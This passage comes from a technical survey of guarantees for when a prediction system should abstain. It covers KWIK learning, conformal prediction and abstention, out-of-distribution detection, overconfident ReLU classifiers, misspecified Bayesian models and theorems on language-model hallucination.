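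If the set of candidate rules is finite and the feedback is noise-free, the system can again answer only when all surviving rules agree. Whenever two disagree, the true answer eliminates at least one, so a system that starts with $|H|$ candidates replies "I don't know" at most $|H|-1$ times.

Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who these two are. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs. Suppose four regulars come on the first night. In 24 of the pairs, the instigator is among these four and the peacemaker is among the other six, so there would be a fight. In the remaining 66 there would be peace, so the system replies "I don't know".

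A fight breaks out, which leaves 24 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. If only the other six regulars come the next night, the system can predict peace, because the instigator is absent under all 24 pairs. It will reply "I don't know" at most 89 times. A system that memorized the outcome for every possible group might have to say it 1,024 times.

An adversarial order of queries can force many abstentions. If the courier weighs parcels in whole grams up to 20 kg, an adversary could send parcels that each rule out just one possible limit, forcing about 20,000 replies of "I don't know". Random parcels from a single source would lead to only about 20 such replies among the first 20,000, because the zone of doubt shrinks quickly. If a weight could be any real number, the adversary could always choose another one inside the zone, and there would be no cap on the number of such replies.

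Some simple rules are also hard to learn this way. Suppose a grant requires applicants to meet every condition in an unknown subset of 40 yes-or-no conditions. A system that may guess can learn the subset with at most 41 mistakes by answering "no" when unsure. A KWIK system may need to reply "I don't know" on the order of a million times to learn it, because it must do so even when the guess would have been right.

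Random outcomes further increase the number of abstentions required. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the KWIK method first outputs "I don't know" 738 times. Both KWIK learning and perfect selective classification also require the true rule to be among the candidates, since otherwise the candidates not ruled out by the data can all give the same wrong answer.

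### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the answers of any trained model, however poor, into lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It does not require a list of candidate rules. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose an app assigns a probability to each bird species that might be singing in a recording, and its developers want lists that contain the correct species 90% of the time.

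1. They collect 99 labelled recordings that played no part in training.
2. They give each recording a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the app assigned to the correct species.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7.
4. For each new recording, the app lists every species with a score of at most 0.7, meaning a probability of at least 0.3.

If the app assigns 48% to marsh tit and 41% to willow tit, it lists both. The list contains the true species with a probability of at least 90%. This follows from ranking the new recording's score for its true species together with the other 99 scores. If every ordering of the 100 recordings is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). The list contains the true species whenever that rank is 90 or lower.

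For $n$ scores and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the developers take the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Statisticians call the share of lists that contain the right answer "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of queries a system answers.

The model's quality affects only the length of the lists. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the lists would be random samples of labels, just large enough to reach the target hit rate.

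The assumption that the order carries no information is called exchangeability. It holds if all the recordings come independently from one source, but it fails if the developers calibrate the app in Britain and then release it in Japan. The app might then assign 85% to "robin" for a species that isn't in its catalogue and list only the robin. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) studies guarantees of the form $1-\alpha-\eta$ for such cases, where $\eta$ allows for the lack of exchangeability. The calibration recordings must also be ones that weren't used to train the app. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the simplest proof assumes that the training data are independent of both the calibration data and the new query.

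A designer might want the app to answer only when its list contains a single species and abstain otherwise. The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to these answers alone. Suppose that out of 100 recordings, 80 get lists of several species, all containing the right one, and 20 get a single species, which is right in ten cases. Then 90% of the lists contain the right species, but half of the single-species answers are wrong.

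### Conformal abstention in language models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to control wrong answers directly. In the experiments, Google's language model Gemini Pro answered each question once and then generated ten more answers with some randomness. The model then judged how many of these matched the first one. The system gave the first answer if the number of matches reached a threshold $\lambda$, and otherwise abstained.

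To set the threshold, they used $n$ calibration questions with known answers. If $w(\lambda)$ is the number of these that the system answers wrongly at threshold $\lambda$, their rule takes the smallest $\lambda$ with

$$\frac{w(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new question as a wrong answer. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the rule permits at most four wrong answers. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the probability that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

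That 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only a tenth of them, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose this measure because it cannot increase as the threshold rises, which their proof requires. The selective risk can rise or fall, since a higher threshold may remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. They point out that the threshold search in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* may therefore fail to find a threshold that meets its target.

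Agreement between answers also can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all its attempts on five of the 99 calibration questions, it can meet the 5% target only by abstaining on every question.

In tests on two question sets, the method kept the rate of wrong answers within the chosen limits. On the set with many long answers, it abstained less often than methods based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and on the set with short answers it did about as well as they did. Judging whether a long answer is correct is error-prone. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the language model as the judge and found four errors in the 100 judgments they checked by hand. They calculate that the true error rate could exceed the measured one by up to five percentage points.

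Users may also want a guarantee for their particular calibration set, not just an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration questions, a simple bound that holds for 95% of calibration sets requires a safety margin of about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the average guarantee. Systems that chain several steps also need a guarantee that covers all the steps together, because two steps that each succeed 90% of the time could both succeed as little as 80% of the time. *PASC* (2026) develops joint guarantees for such pipelines.

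### Why there is no guarantee for each query

A system can be right on 95% of all queries and still be wrong on every query from a small group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how much a drug should lower their blood pressure, such as "by 10–15 mmHg". Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if that group makes up at most 5% of patients.

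Could a method guarantee 95% for every individual patient, whatever the distribution of the data? Earlier work by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman shows that it could do so only by giving uselessly wide ranges. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a patient whose exact combination of measurements has zero probability of recurring.
2. Imagine a second world that differs only for patients almost identical to this one, who all have some other outcome $y$.
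3. If this group is small enough, the training data almost certainly include nobody from it. The method then has the same data in both worlds and produces the same range.
4. Since the guarantee also holds in the second world, the range must contain $y$ with a probability of about 95%.
5. The outcome $y$ could be any number, so the range must contain every number with about that probability, and its average width is infinite.

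By the same argument, the bird app would put every species on its list about 90% of the time. A guarantee for each individual query needs some assumption that similar queries have similar answers.

A weaker promise would be a 95% hit rate for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A 99.5% hit rate overall guarantees this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. However, this makes the ranges very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. Naming the groups in advance, for instance groups of similar patients, allows better results, although this gets harder as the collection of groups becomes more complex. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews other ways to relax the promise or add assumptions about the data.

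### Detecting inputs from another source

When a guarantee requires new queries to come from the same source as the old ones, an obvious remedy is a detector that flags inputs from elsewhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a system can learn such a detector from ordinary inputs alone. They call the task learnable if a single procedure, given enough ordinary inputs, comes close to the best achievable error rate for every permitted combination of ordinary and outside sources.

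With no restrictions on these sources, the task is not learnable, partly because the same input can come from both. Starlings can imitate curlews, so a recording that sounds like a curlew may come from a starling, which the app doesn't cover. Whether the app should flag such recordings depends on what proportion of them come from starlings. The app can't learn this proportion from its training recordings because they contain no starlings.

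The task can remain unlearnable even if no input can come from both sources. Suppose a shop's payment terminal has processed thousands of valid gift cards with numbers spread over a huge range, and thieves have copied one card whose number the terminal has never processed. The valid numbers don't indicate which number the thieves will use. If the terminal accepts every unfamiliar number, it accepts the copied card, and if it rejects them all, it turns away nearly every new customer.

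Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, idealize this problem by treating the numbers as a continuous line and the outside source as a single point. Any finite set of ordinary inputs is compatible with infinitely many outside sources, and a detector that guards against all of them has to reject almost everything. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share $\alpha$ of queries comes from outside, no procedure can keep its error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every case. For $\alpha = 10\%$, this floor is 9%, only one percentage point below the error rate of accepting everything.

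Fang and colleagues also show that, for certain standard neural networks, if ordinary and outside inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the theorem offers little reassurance in practice.

### When detection becomes learnable

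Detection becomes possible with an assumption about how outside inputs relate to ordinary ones. The simplest is that every outside input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every ordinary one. The detector then accepts a new input if it is within $\tau$ of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an outside input, and it flags fewer ordinary ones as the training examples cover more of the ordinary region.

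Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two senses of learnable. In uniform learning, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. In non-uniform learning, no fixed number is enough for all cases, so the procedure keeps collecting examples until it can stop. A known gap makes non-uniform learning possible, and adding a known limit on the size of the ordinary region makes the learning uniform.

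Even then, the number of examples required can be enormous. If each of ten measurements ranges over ten times the gap, the examples may need to fill roughly $10^{10}$ separate cells.

The results that assume a gap between ordinary and outside inputs also hold without one if the two kinds don't overlap and the probability density of one kind is smooth, meaning it can't change faster than a known rate. Few inputs of that kind then lie close to the other kind.

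Another option is to assume that the ordinary region is convex, meaning it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. The detector then accepts any input in the region enclosed by the examples. This works non-uniformly if the ordinary inputs have a probability density, but it can fail if most of them lie on the region's curved edge, for the same geometric reason as with the two arcs.

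Fang and colleagues study the case where the designer knows that the ordinary inputs come from one of finitely many distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single detector is close to optimal both on the ordinary inputs and against every permitted outside source. They conclude that one shouldn't expect any detection algorithm to work universally.

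All these conditions are boundary assumptions. No one can confirm from ordinary inputs alone that a gap exists, because the gap also depends on where the outside inputs lie. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well in tests because the test data happen to have such favourable properties.

### Learning from the new inputs themselves

A system can do better if it has a batch of the new inputs, even without their correct answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use such a batch to limit both errors on the new inputs, which can come from any source, and abstentions on ordinary ones. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

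1. Find a rule $h$ that fits the labelled training examples.
2. Look for another candidate rule that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.
4. If there is none, answer the remaining inputs with $h$.

Suppose the shop's system has learned a limit of 10 kg, and 300 of the next 1,000 parcels weigh 9.9 kg. A limit of 9.85 kg fits the records equally well but gives a different answer for all 300, so Rejectron abstains on them. If limits that fit the records gave different answers for only two of the 1,000 parcels, Rejectron could answer all 1,000 and risk two errors.

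The errors stay limited because the true rule is one of the candidates. If $h$ were wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. The algorithm also never rejects a training example and stops after a limited number of rounds, so it is unlikely to abstain often on new inputs from the same source as the training examples.

The bounds depend on the VC dimension $d$ of the candidate rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For a threshold on a line, $d=1$. With $n$ labelled examples and $n$ unlabelled new inputs, let

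$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system wrongly answers at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of inputs from the new source and abstains on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary ones. For a threshold and 95% confidence, these limits are about 2.2% and 1.1% with a million examples of each kind, and 19% and 9.4% with 10,000 of each. These are worst-case bounds, and actual performance may be much better.

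The dependence on $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable for some classes of rules. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing errors and abstentions to 1% takes about $10{,}000d$ examples, compared with $100d$ for ordinary learning, where training and test examples come from the same source.

Abstentions on the new inputs have no such limit, because rejecting all of them may be correct. The share rejected is at most the ordinary abstention rate plus a measure of how far the two distributions differ. This measure reaches 100% when the distributions have no inputs in common.

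The batch is essential because a single input may look ordinary. An adversary who finds one error can submit the same input a thousand times, and a system that judges each input separately will repeat the error. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack on a classifier of handwritten lower-case letters. They also tested a natural shift by mixing in capital letters. A variant of their algorithm achieved high accuracy, and most of the inputs it rejected were adversarial or capitals.

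The guarantee still assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same. If the courier changes its limit to 8 kg, the system will get the wrong limit from the old records, however many unlabelled parcels it sees. Waiting for a batch is impractical when someone needs an immediate answer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a later check can still be useful, for instance to discover that a cluster of unusual lung scans came from a new disease. Rejectron must also find the rule with the fewest errors even when no rule fits the data perfectly, which can be computationally intractable even for linear classifiers.

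In 2023, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift, which addresses this computational problem by making one decision about the whole batch. The system runs a test on the training examples and the unlabelled new inputs. If the batch passes, the system must produce a classifier with a low error rate on the new inputs, and if it fails, the system may decline the batch. Batches from the training source must pass with high probability, which rules out a test that rejects everything.

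The shop could apply this idea by counting the new parcels in its zone of doubt. If they make up at most 1% of the batch, any limit within the zone gives an error rate of at most 1%. With 1,000 recorded parcels, an ordinary batch will usually pass, because the zone contains only about 0.2% of parcels on average. But if 5% of the new parcels fall in the zone, the system declines the whole batch, while Rejectron would decline only the parcels in the zone. In return, Klivans and his co-authors obtained efficient algorithms for linear classifiers and some other classes of rules, assuming the training inputs follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian.

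### Assumptions and costs compared

| Guarantee | What must be assumed | Cost in coverage or computation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect selective classification: no errors on answered queries | The true rule is among the candidates and the examples are correct; any promise about coverage also needs new queries from the same source | Abstains on about $2/m$ of queries for a threshold, but possibly on all of them for linear classifiers |
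| KWIK: accurate answers to queries in any order, with a cap on "I don't know" replies | The true rule is among the candidates, and feedback follows each "I don't know" | Up to one reply fewer than the number of candidates in the noise-free case; exponentially many replies for some simple rules |
| Conformal prediction: lists contain the right answer at a chosen rate | New queries are exchangeable with the calibration data | Long lists if the model is poor; no useful guarantee for each individual query |
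| Conformal abstention: a limit on wrong answers as a share of all queries | Exchangeability and a reliable way to mark answers | Several model responses per query; may abstain on everything |
| OOD detection by distance: no outside input accepted | A known gap between ordinary and outside inputs | The number of examples can grow exponentially with the number of measurements |
| Rejectron: few errors on new inputs from any source and few abstentions on ordinary ones | The true rule is among the candidates and stays the same; a batch of unlabelled new inputs is available | May reject all inputs from a very different source; needs a search that can be intractable |
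| Testable learning: low error on any batch that passes a test | A rule that works for both sources; for the efficient algorithms, a known distribution of training inputs | May decline a whole batch because of a few doubtful inputs |

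## How a wrong boundary assumption produces confident errors

Several of these guarantees hold only if the true rule is among the candidates. If it isn't, a system can do every calculation correctly and still confidently give a wrong answer. The airport's database gave such an answer about Aberdeen after an administrator wrongly declared the database complete. Classifiers, Bayesian reasoners and selective rules can fail in the same way.

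### A classifier with a closed list

Suppose a recycling plant uses a camera to sort items into metal, plastic and glass. A neural network gives each class a score, which can be any number, and the softmax function turns the scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

A lithium battery comes down the belt, and the classifier scores it 8 for metal, 2 for plastic and 1 for glass. The exponentials of these scores are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability of metal is 2,981 out of 2,991, or 99.7%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the classifier can't assign any probability to batteries.

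Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −92, −98 and −99 would also give metal 99.7%, so even if very low scores meant the item resembled none of the classes, softmax would discard that information.

Perhaps 99.7% of the metal, plastic and glass items that look like this one really are metal. But if a share $q$ of all the items that look like this one belong to no listed class, the probability of metal is $0.997(1-q)$, which is about 50% if half of them are batteries. The training pictures show only metal, plastic and glass, so they contain no information about $q$, and softmax in effect sets it to zero.

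### Why confidence can grow with distance

One might hope that the scores would even out for inputs unlike anything in the training data. For a large family of networks, the opposite happens far enough out. These networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the network's confidence in some class towards 100%. The proof has four steps:

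1. Each unit is either on or off. While no unit switches, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and there are finitely many such regions.
2. A straight line outwards from the origin cannot re-enter a convex region it has left. Since the number of regions is finite, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
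3. In that last region, each score changes at a constant rate with distance. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one of them pulls ahead and its lead grows without limit.
4. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability that approaches 100%.

For example, with two classes, a class whose score is 2 higher than the other's has a probability of 88%. If that lead is proportional to distance, the probability is 98.2% at twice the distance and 99.995% at five times the distance. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

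Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, only delays the rise in confidence. Chow's rule doesn't help either, because the confidence eventually passes any cutoff below 100%.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures. Hein and colleagues tested this case by brightening images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median brightening factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. Even without brightening, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 82.5% on noise and 94.9% on real test photographs.

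Combining several networks does not avoid the problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that common uncertainty scores computed from several ReLU classifiers also settle at fixed values as inputs become extreme. It is less clear whether the theorem extends to the smoother units in many current networks. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn that it does not automatically do so, although in their measurement the output of a network using GELU, one of these smoother units, also diverged on both sides of the training data.

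### Repairs for distant inputs

One fix is to train the network to give low confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues did this by searching near each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and penalizing its confidence there. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But average confidence stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other classes but look much more like the training pictures. Brightening noise could still push confidence to 99.9%, though the median brightening factor needed rose to 45.

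Another repair treats the network's weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes it is enough to put a Gaussian distribution on the weights of the last layer. Suppose that at distance $\alpha$ one class leads by $\alpha m$, with a standard deviation of $\alpha s$. The confidence is then approximately

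$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha m}{\sqrt{1+\pi\alpha^2 s^2/8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that converts a lead into a probability. The limit is below 100%, but it may not be far below. It is 83% if $m = s$ and 99.2% if $m = 3s$. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers add a source of uncertainty whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. This outpaces the lead, so the confidence falls to an even split between the classes.

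Changing the architecture can also help. In a radial basis function network, every score fades to zero far from the training examples, so the classes end up equally probable. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single normalization step keeps the expected outputs of infinitely wide trained networks bounded, however far an input is from the training data. A bounded output can still be overconfident, because with two classes a score lead of only 6 gives a probability of 99.8%.

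All these guarantees concern inputs far from the training data. A battery in a steel case may be close to that data because it can look much like a small can.

### Bayesian updating when every hypothesis is false

Suppose a gambler is certain that a coin lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time, and he considers the two equally likely. The coin is in fact fair, and it lands heads 50 times in 100 flips. Each head is 0.6/0.3 = 2 times as probable under the 60% hypothesis, and each tail is 0.4/0.7 = 4/7 times as probable. The odds in favour of 60% are therefore

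$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{50}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{50} = \left(\frac{8}{7}\right)^{50} \approx 794.$$

The gambler is now 99.9% sure of something false, although he has applied Bayes' rule correctly. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds would be about $10^{29}$ to 1.

The general result uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis $q$ predicts the data than the true distribution $p$ does:

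$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For the fair coin, the KL divergence is 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis. The log odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis grow on average by the difference, 0.067 per flip, so the odds grow exponentially. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even if none is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a very broad class of models that belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that collecting more data generally doesn't help.

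The best of the hypotheses being considered can still fit the data terribly. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an example that compares a fixed success rate with a lower, unknown rate, where all lower values are equally likely. If every one of $n$ trials succeeds, the odds favour the fixed value by $n+1$ to 1. So after 99 heads in a row, someone who allows only "exactly 10%" and "less than 10%" as the chance of heads would favour exactly 10% by 100 to 1.

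Belief can become extreme even when the evidence favours neither hypothesis. If the gambler allows only a 40% or 60% chance of heads for his fair coin, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, and the odds in favour of 60% are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus tails. After 10,000 flips, that difference is typically around 100 either way. In about 91% of such runs he ends up more than 99% sure of one hypothesis, and it is equally likely to be either one. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) found the same polarization between equally wrong models when studying why Bayesian methods give spuriously high probabilities to evolutionary trees.

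*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* reports a direct test. The researchers compared several models of how neurons connect, using data simulated from one of them, and then removed that model from the list. The probability gathered on one or two of the remaining models instead of spreading evenly over them. The comparison was still informative, because almost all the models that got zero probability were the ones least similar to the true one.

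When every hypothesis is wrong, Bayesian inference doesn't always favor the least bad one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted regression models that assume constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, Bayesian inference favored worse and worse models.

### Checking the model against the data

The gambler could discover his mistake by checking whether a 60% coin would be likely to produce what he saw. Such a coin gives 50 or fewer heads in 100 flips about 2.7% of the time, which is only mildly suspicious, although his odds have already reached 794 to 1. For 500 or fewer heads in 1,000 flips, the probability is about one in ten billion. More data would therefore expose the false premise, but only if he makes this check. Bayes' rule doesn't require it, because the rule compares the hypotheses only with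 each other.

A posterior predictive check compares the data a fitted model predicts with the data actually observed. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* recommends it for drug trials, where overconfident conclusions can endanger public health. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* describes a model of the horsefly family tree whose parameter estimates passed a calibration test based on simulations. But the trees predicted by the fitted model had slightly different proportions from those inferred from the data, which showed that the model was wrong.

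A check can find only the faults it tests for. If a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the number of heads would fit a fair coin, and only a check on the order of the flips would reveal the pattern. Checks also need accumulated data, but the recycling plant must decide about each item as it arrives.

Other repairs change the updating rule. Jewson reviews methods that raise each likelihood to a power below 1. A power of one half cuts the gambler's odds from 794 to 28, but another hundred flips with the same share of heads bring them back to 794. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes weighting the hypotheses so that their combined prediction fits the data best. With enough flips, the gambler would put about one third of his belief on 30% and two thirds on 60%, which together predict 50% heads, and he would stay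 uncertain between them however long he watched. But if the coin landed heads 90% of the time, no mixture of the two could predict more than 60%, so all his belief would again go to one false hypothesis.

### When all the candidate rules are wrong

Suppose a seed company wants to use soil temperature to predict whether its lettuce seeds will germinate. The seeds germinate only between 8 and 30 °C, but the company's system considers only rules of the form "germinates above a certain temperature". The company's records come from spring sowings between 2 and 25 °C. The warmest failure was at 7 °C and the coldest success at 9 °C.

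The system assumes that seeds germinate at any temperature above a single threshold. Every threshold between 7 and 9 °C fits the records, so the system abstains at 8.5 °C. A greenhouse at 38 °C is above all of these thresholds, so the system confidently predicts that the seeds will germinate there, but they do not.

If the true rule had been a threshold, agreement would have guaranteed a correct answer wherever the query came from. Without that assumption, agreement gives only a statistical guarantee, and only for queries from the same source as the records. If 100 random spring sowings included none above 30 °C, such sowings probably make up less than 3% of all spring sowings, so these errors will be rare in spring. They could be common for greenhouse customers, who might ask only about sowings above 30 °C.

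A single recorded failure at 35 °C would expose the mistake, because no threshold would then fit all the records. But a system designed to tolerate errors in its data might treat that record as an error.

The company could also let the system consider rules with both a lower and an upper limit, so that it would abstain above 25 °C, where its records end. Adding ever more rules would not solve the problem, though, because a system that considered every possible rule would have to abstain on any temperature not in the records.

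Rocha and colleagues tested how much this choice matters, using a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from its centre. A model that used the exact form of the underlying rule could work out the answers to 56.3% of distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to those queries, while distance-based methods flagged them as the most uncertain. The exact model could identify which answers the data determined only because it had the right kind of rule, and with a different kind it could have been as wrong as the lettuce system.

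### Reserving probability for "other"

In each of these cases, the system assigns all its probability to the listed options, so evidence against one favours the others. The obvious remedy is to add an "other" option. Using it in a calculation requires two more probabilities, that of "other" before the evidence and that of the evidence if "other" is true.

If the gambler divides his belief equally between 30%, 60% and "other", his conclusion depends on what he takes "other" to mean. *Marginal Likelihoods in Phylogenetics* also uses 50 heads in 100 flips to compare different prior assumptions about a coin.

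| Meaning of "other" | Probability it gives to 50 heads in 100 flips | Final belief in "60% heads" | Final belief in "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 7.96% | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Every rate of heads is equally likely | 0.99% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| A trick coin: 10% or 90% heads | practically 0 | 99.9% | practically 0 |

"Something else" makes no predictions until someone specifies the alternatives. The version that allows every rate spreads its predictions evenly over all 101 possible numbers of heads, so it gives 50 heads a probability of about 0.99%, slightly less than the 1.03% under the false 60% hypothesis. If the gambler had initially assigned this version a probability of only 1%, he would end up assigning it about 2%.

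Such a broad alternative does work with more data. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, it beats the 60% hypothesis by about 29 million to 1. But a coin is an unusually easy case, because a single number between 0 and 1 can describe any possible rate of heads. The range of objects that might turn up on a recycling belt can't be described so simply.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built a version of "other" into image classifiers. Let $r$ be how many times more probable an image is under a model of ordinary inputs than under a model of outside ones, and let $\lambda$ be the prior odds that an input comes from outside. If the original classifier gives class $y$ a probability of $p_y$ and there are $M$ classes, the new probability is

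$$\frac{r\,p_y+\lambda/M}{r+\lambda}.$$

The model of outside inputs is more spread out than the model of ordinary ones, so $r$ approaches zero far from the training data and every class gets a probability near $1/M$. This provably holds even for ReLU networks.

Closer to the data, the answer depends heavily on $\lambda$. If $r = 10$ for the picture of the battery, the probability of metal is 99.6% with $\lambda = 0.01$, 94% with $\lambda = 1$ and 39% with $\lambda = 100$. Pictures of metal, plastic and glass cannot determine which value is right. Meinke and Hein write that the choice should in principle reflect the cost of overconfidence, but they set $\lambda$ to 1 in their experiments.

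Researchers also have to choose a basis for the model of outside inputs. Meinke and Hein fitted theirs to a collection of 80 million small images, as a stand-in for all possible images. They also considered treating every combination of pixels as equally probable. Almost all such combinations look like noise, so a photograph of a battery would then probably count as ordinary. More ordinary examples can't replace these choices because, as Garov and Chaudhuri showed, such examples fit too many possible outside sources.

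The recycling plant could get both numbers by looking beyond its training pictures. If workers sorted 10,000 items by hand and found 40 batteries, the plant could estimate how common batteries are and would have 40 examples of what they look like. But the estimate would hold only while the mix of waste stayed the same, and the examples would be little help in recognizing the next unlisted object, such as a gas canister.

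## Theorems on why language models answer when they do not know

The recycling plant's classifier had to call the battery metal, plastic or glass, but a language model can reply "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It still gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Several theorems concern why models produce them and whether a model could avoid them.

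### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied how this stage handles arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out by rule from the rest of the text. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out another person's.

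Suppose a model trains on ten sentences from a town's newspaper, each giving someone's birthday. Four give the mayor's, three give the swimming coach's, and the baker, the nurse and the plumber get one sentence each. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how likely the next such sentence is to give the birthday of someone not yet mentioned. His estimate is the share of sentences whose fact appears exactly once, here 3 in 10. The idea is that a sentence picked at random from the ten has a 3 in 10 chance of giving a birthday that the other nine lack. The estimate is rough for so few sentences but becomes accurate for a large corpus.

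A good predictor of the newspaper's text must therefore assign about 30% of its probability to birthdays absent from its training data. It cannot determine which of these dates are right. For each person, only one of the 365 possible dates is correct, so if the model generates sentences with these probabilities, about 29.9% of them will be false.

Kalai and Vempala call such a predictor calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability make up, on average, that same share of real text. They don't mean that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is calibrated in their sense can still assign a confidence of 1 in 365 to each date it invents, and Chow's rule would then withhold the date.

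A model that only repeated its ten sentences would never err, but it would predict poorly because it would assign zero probability to 30% of future sentences. The usual pretraining loss is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over real text, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$, and it becomes infinite if any of those sentences appears.

For $n$ training documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

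$$\text{error rate} \ \ge\ \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

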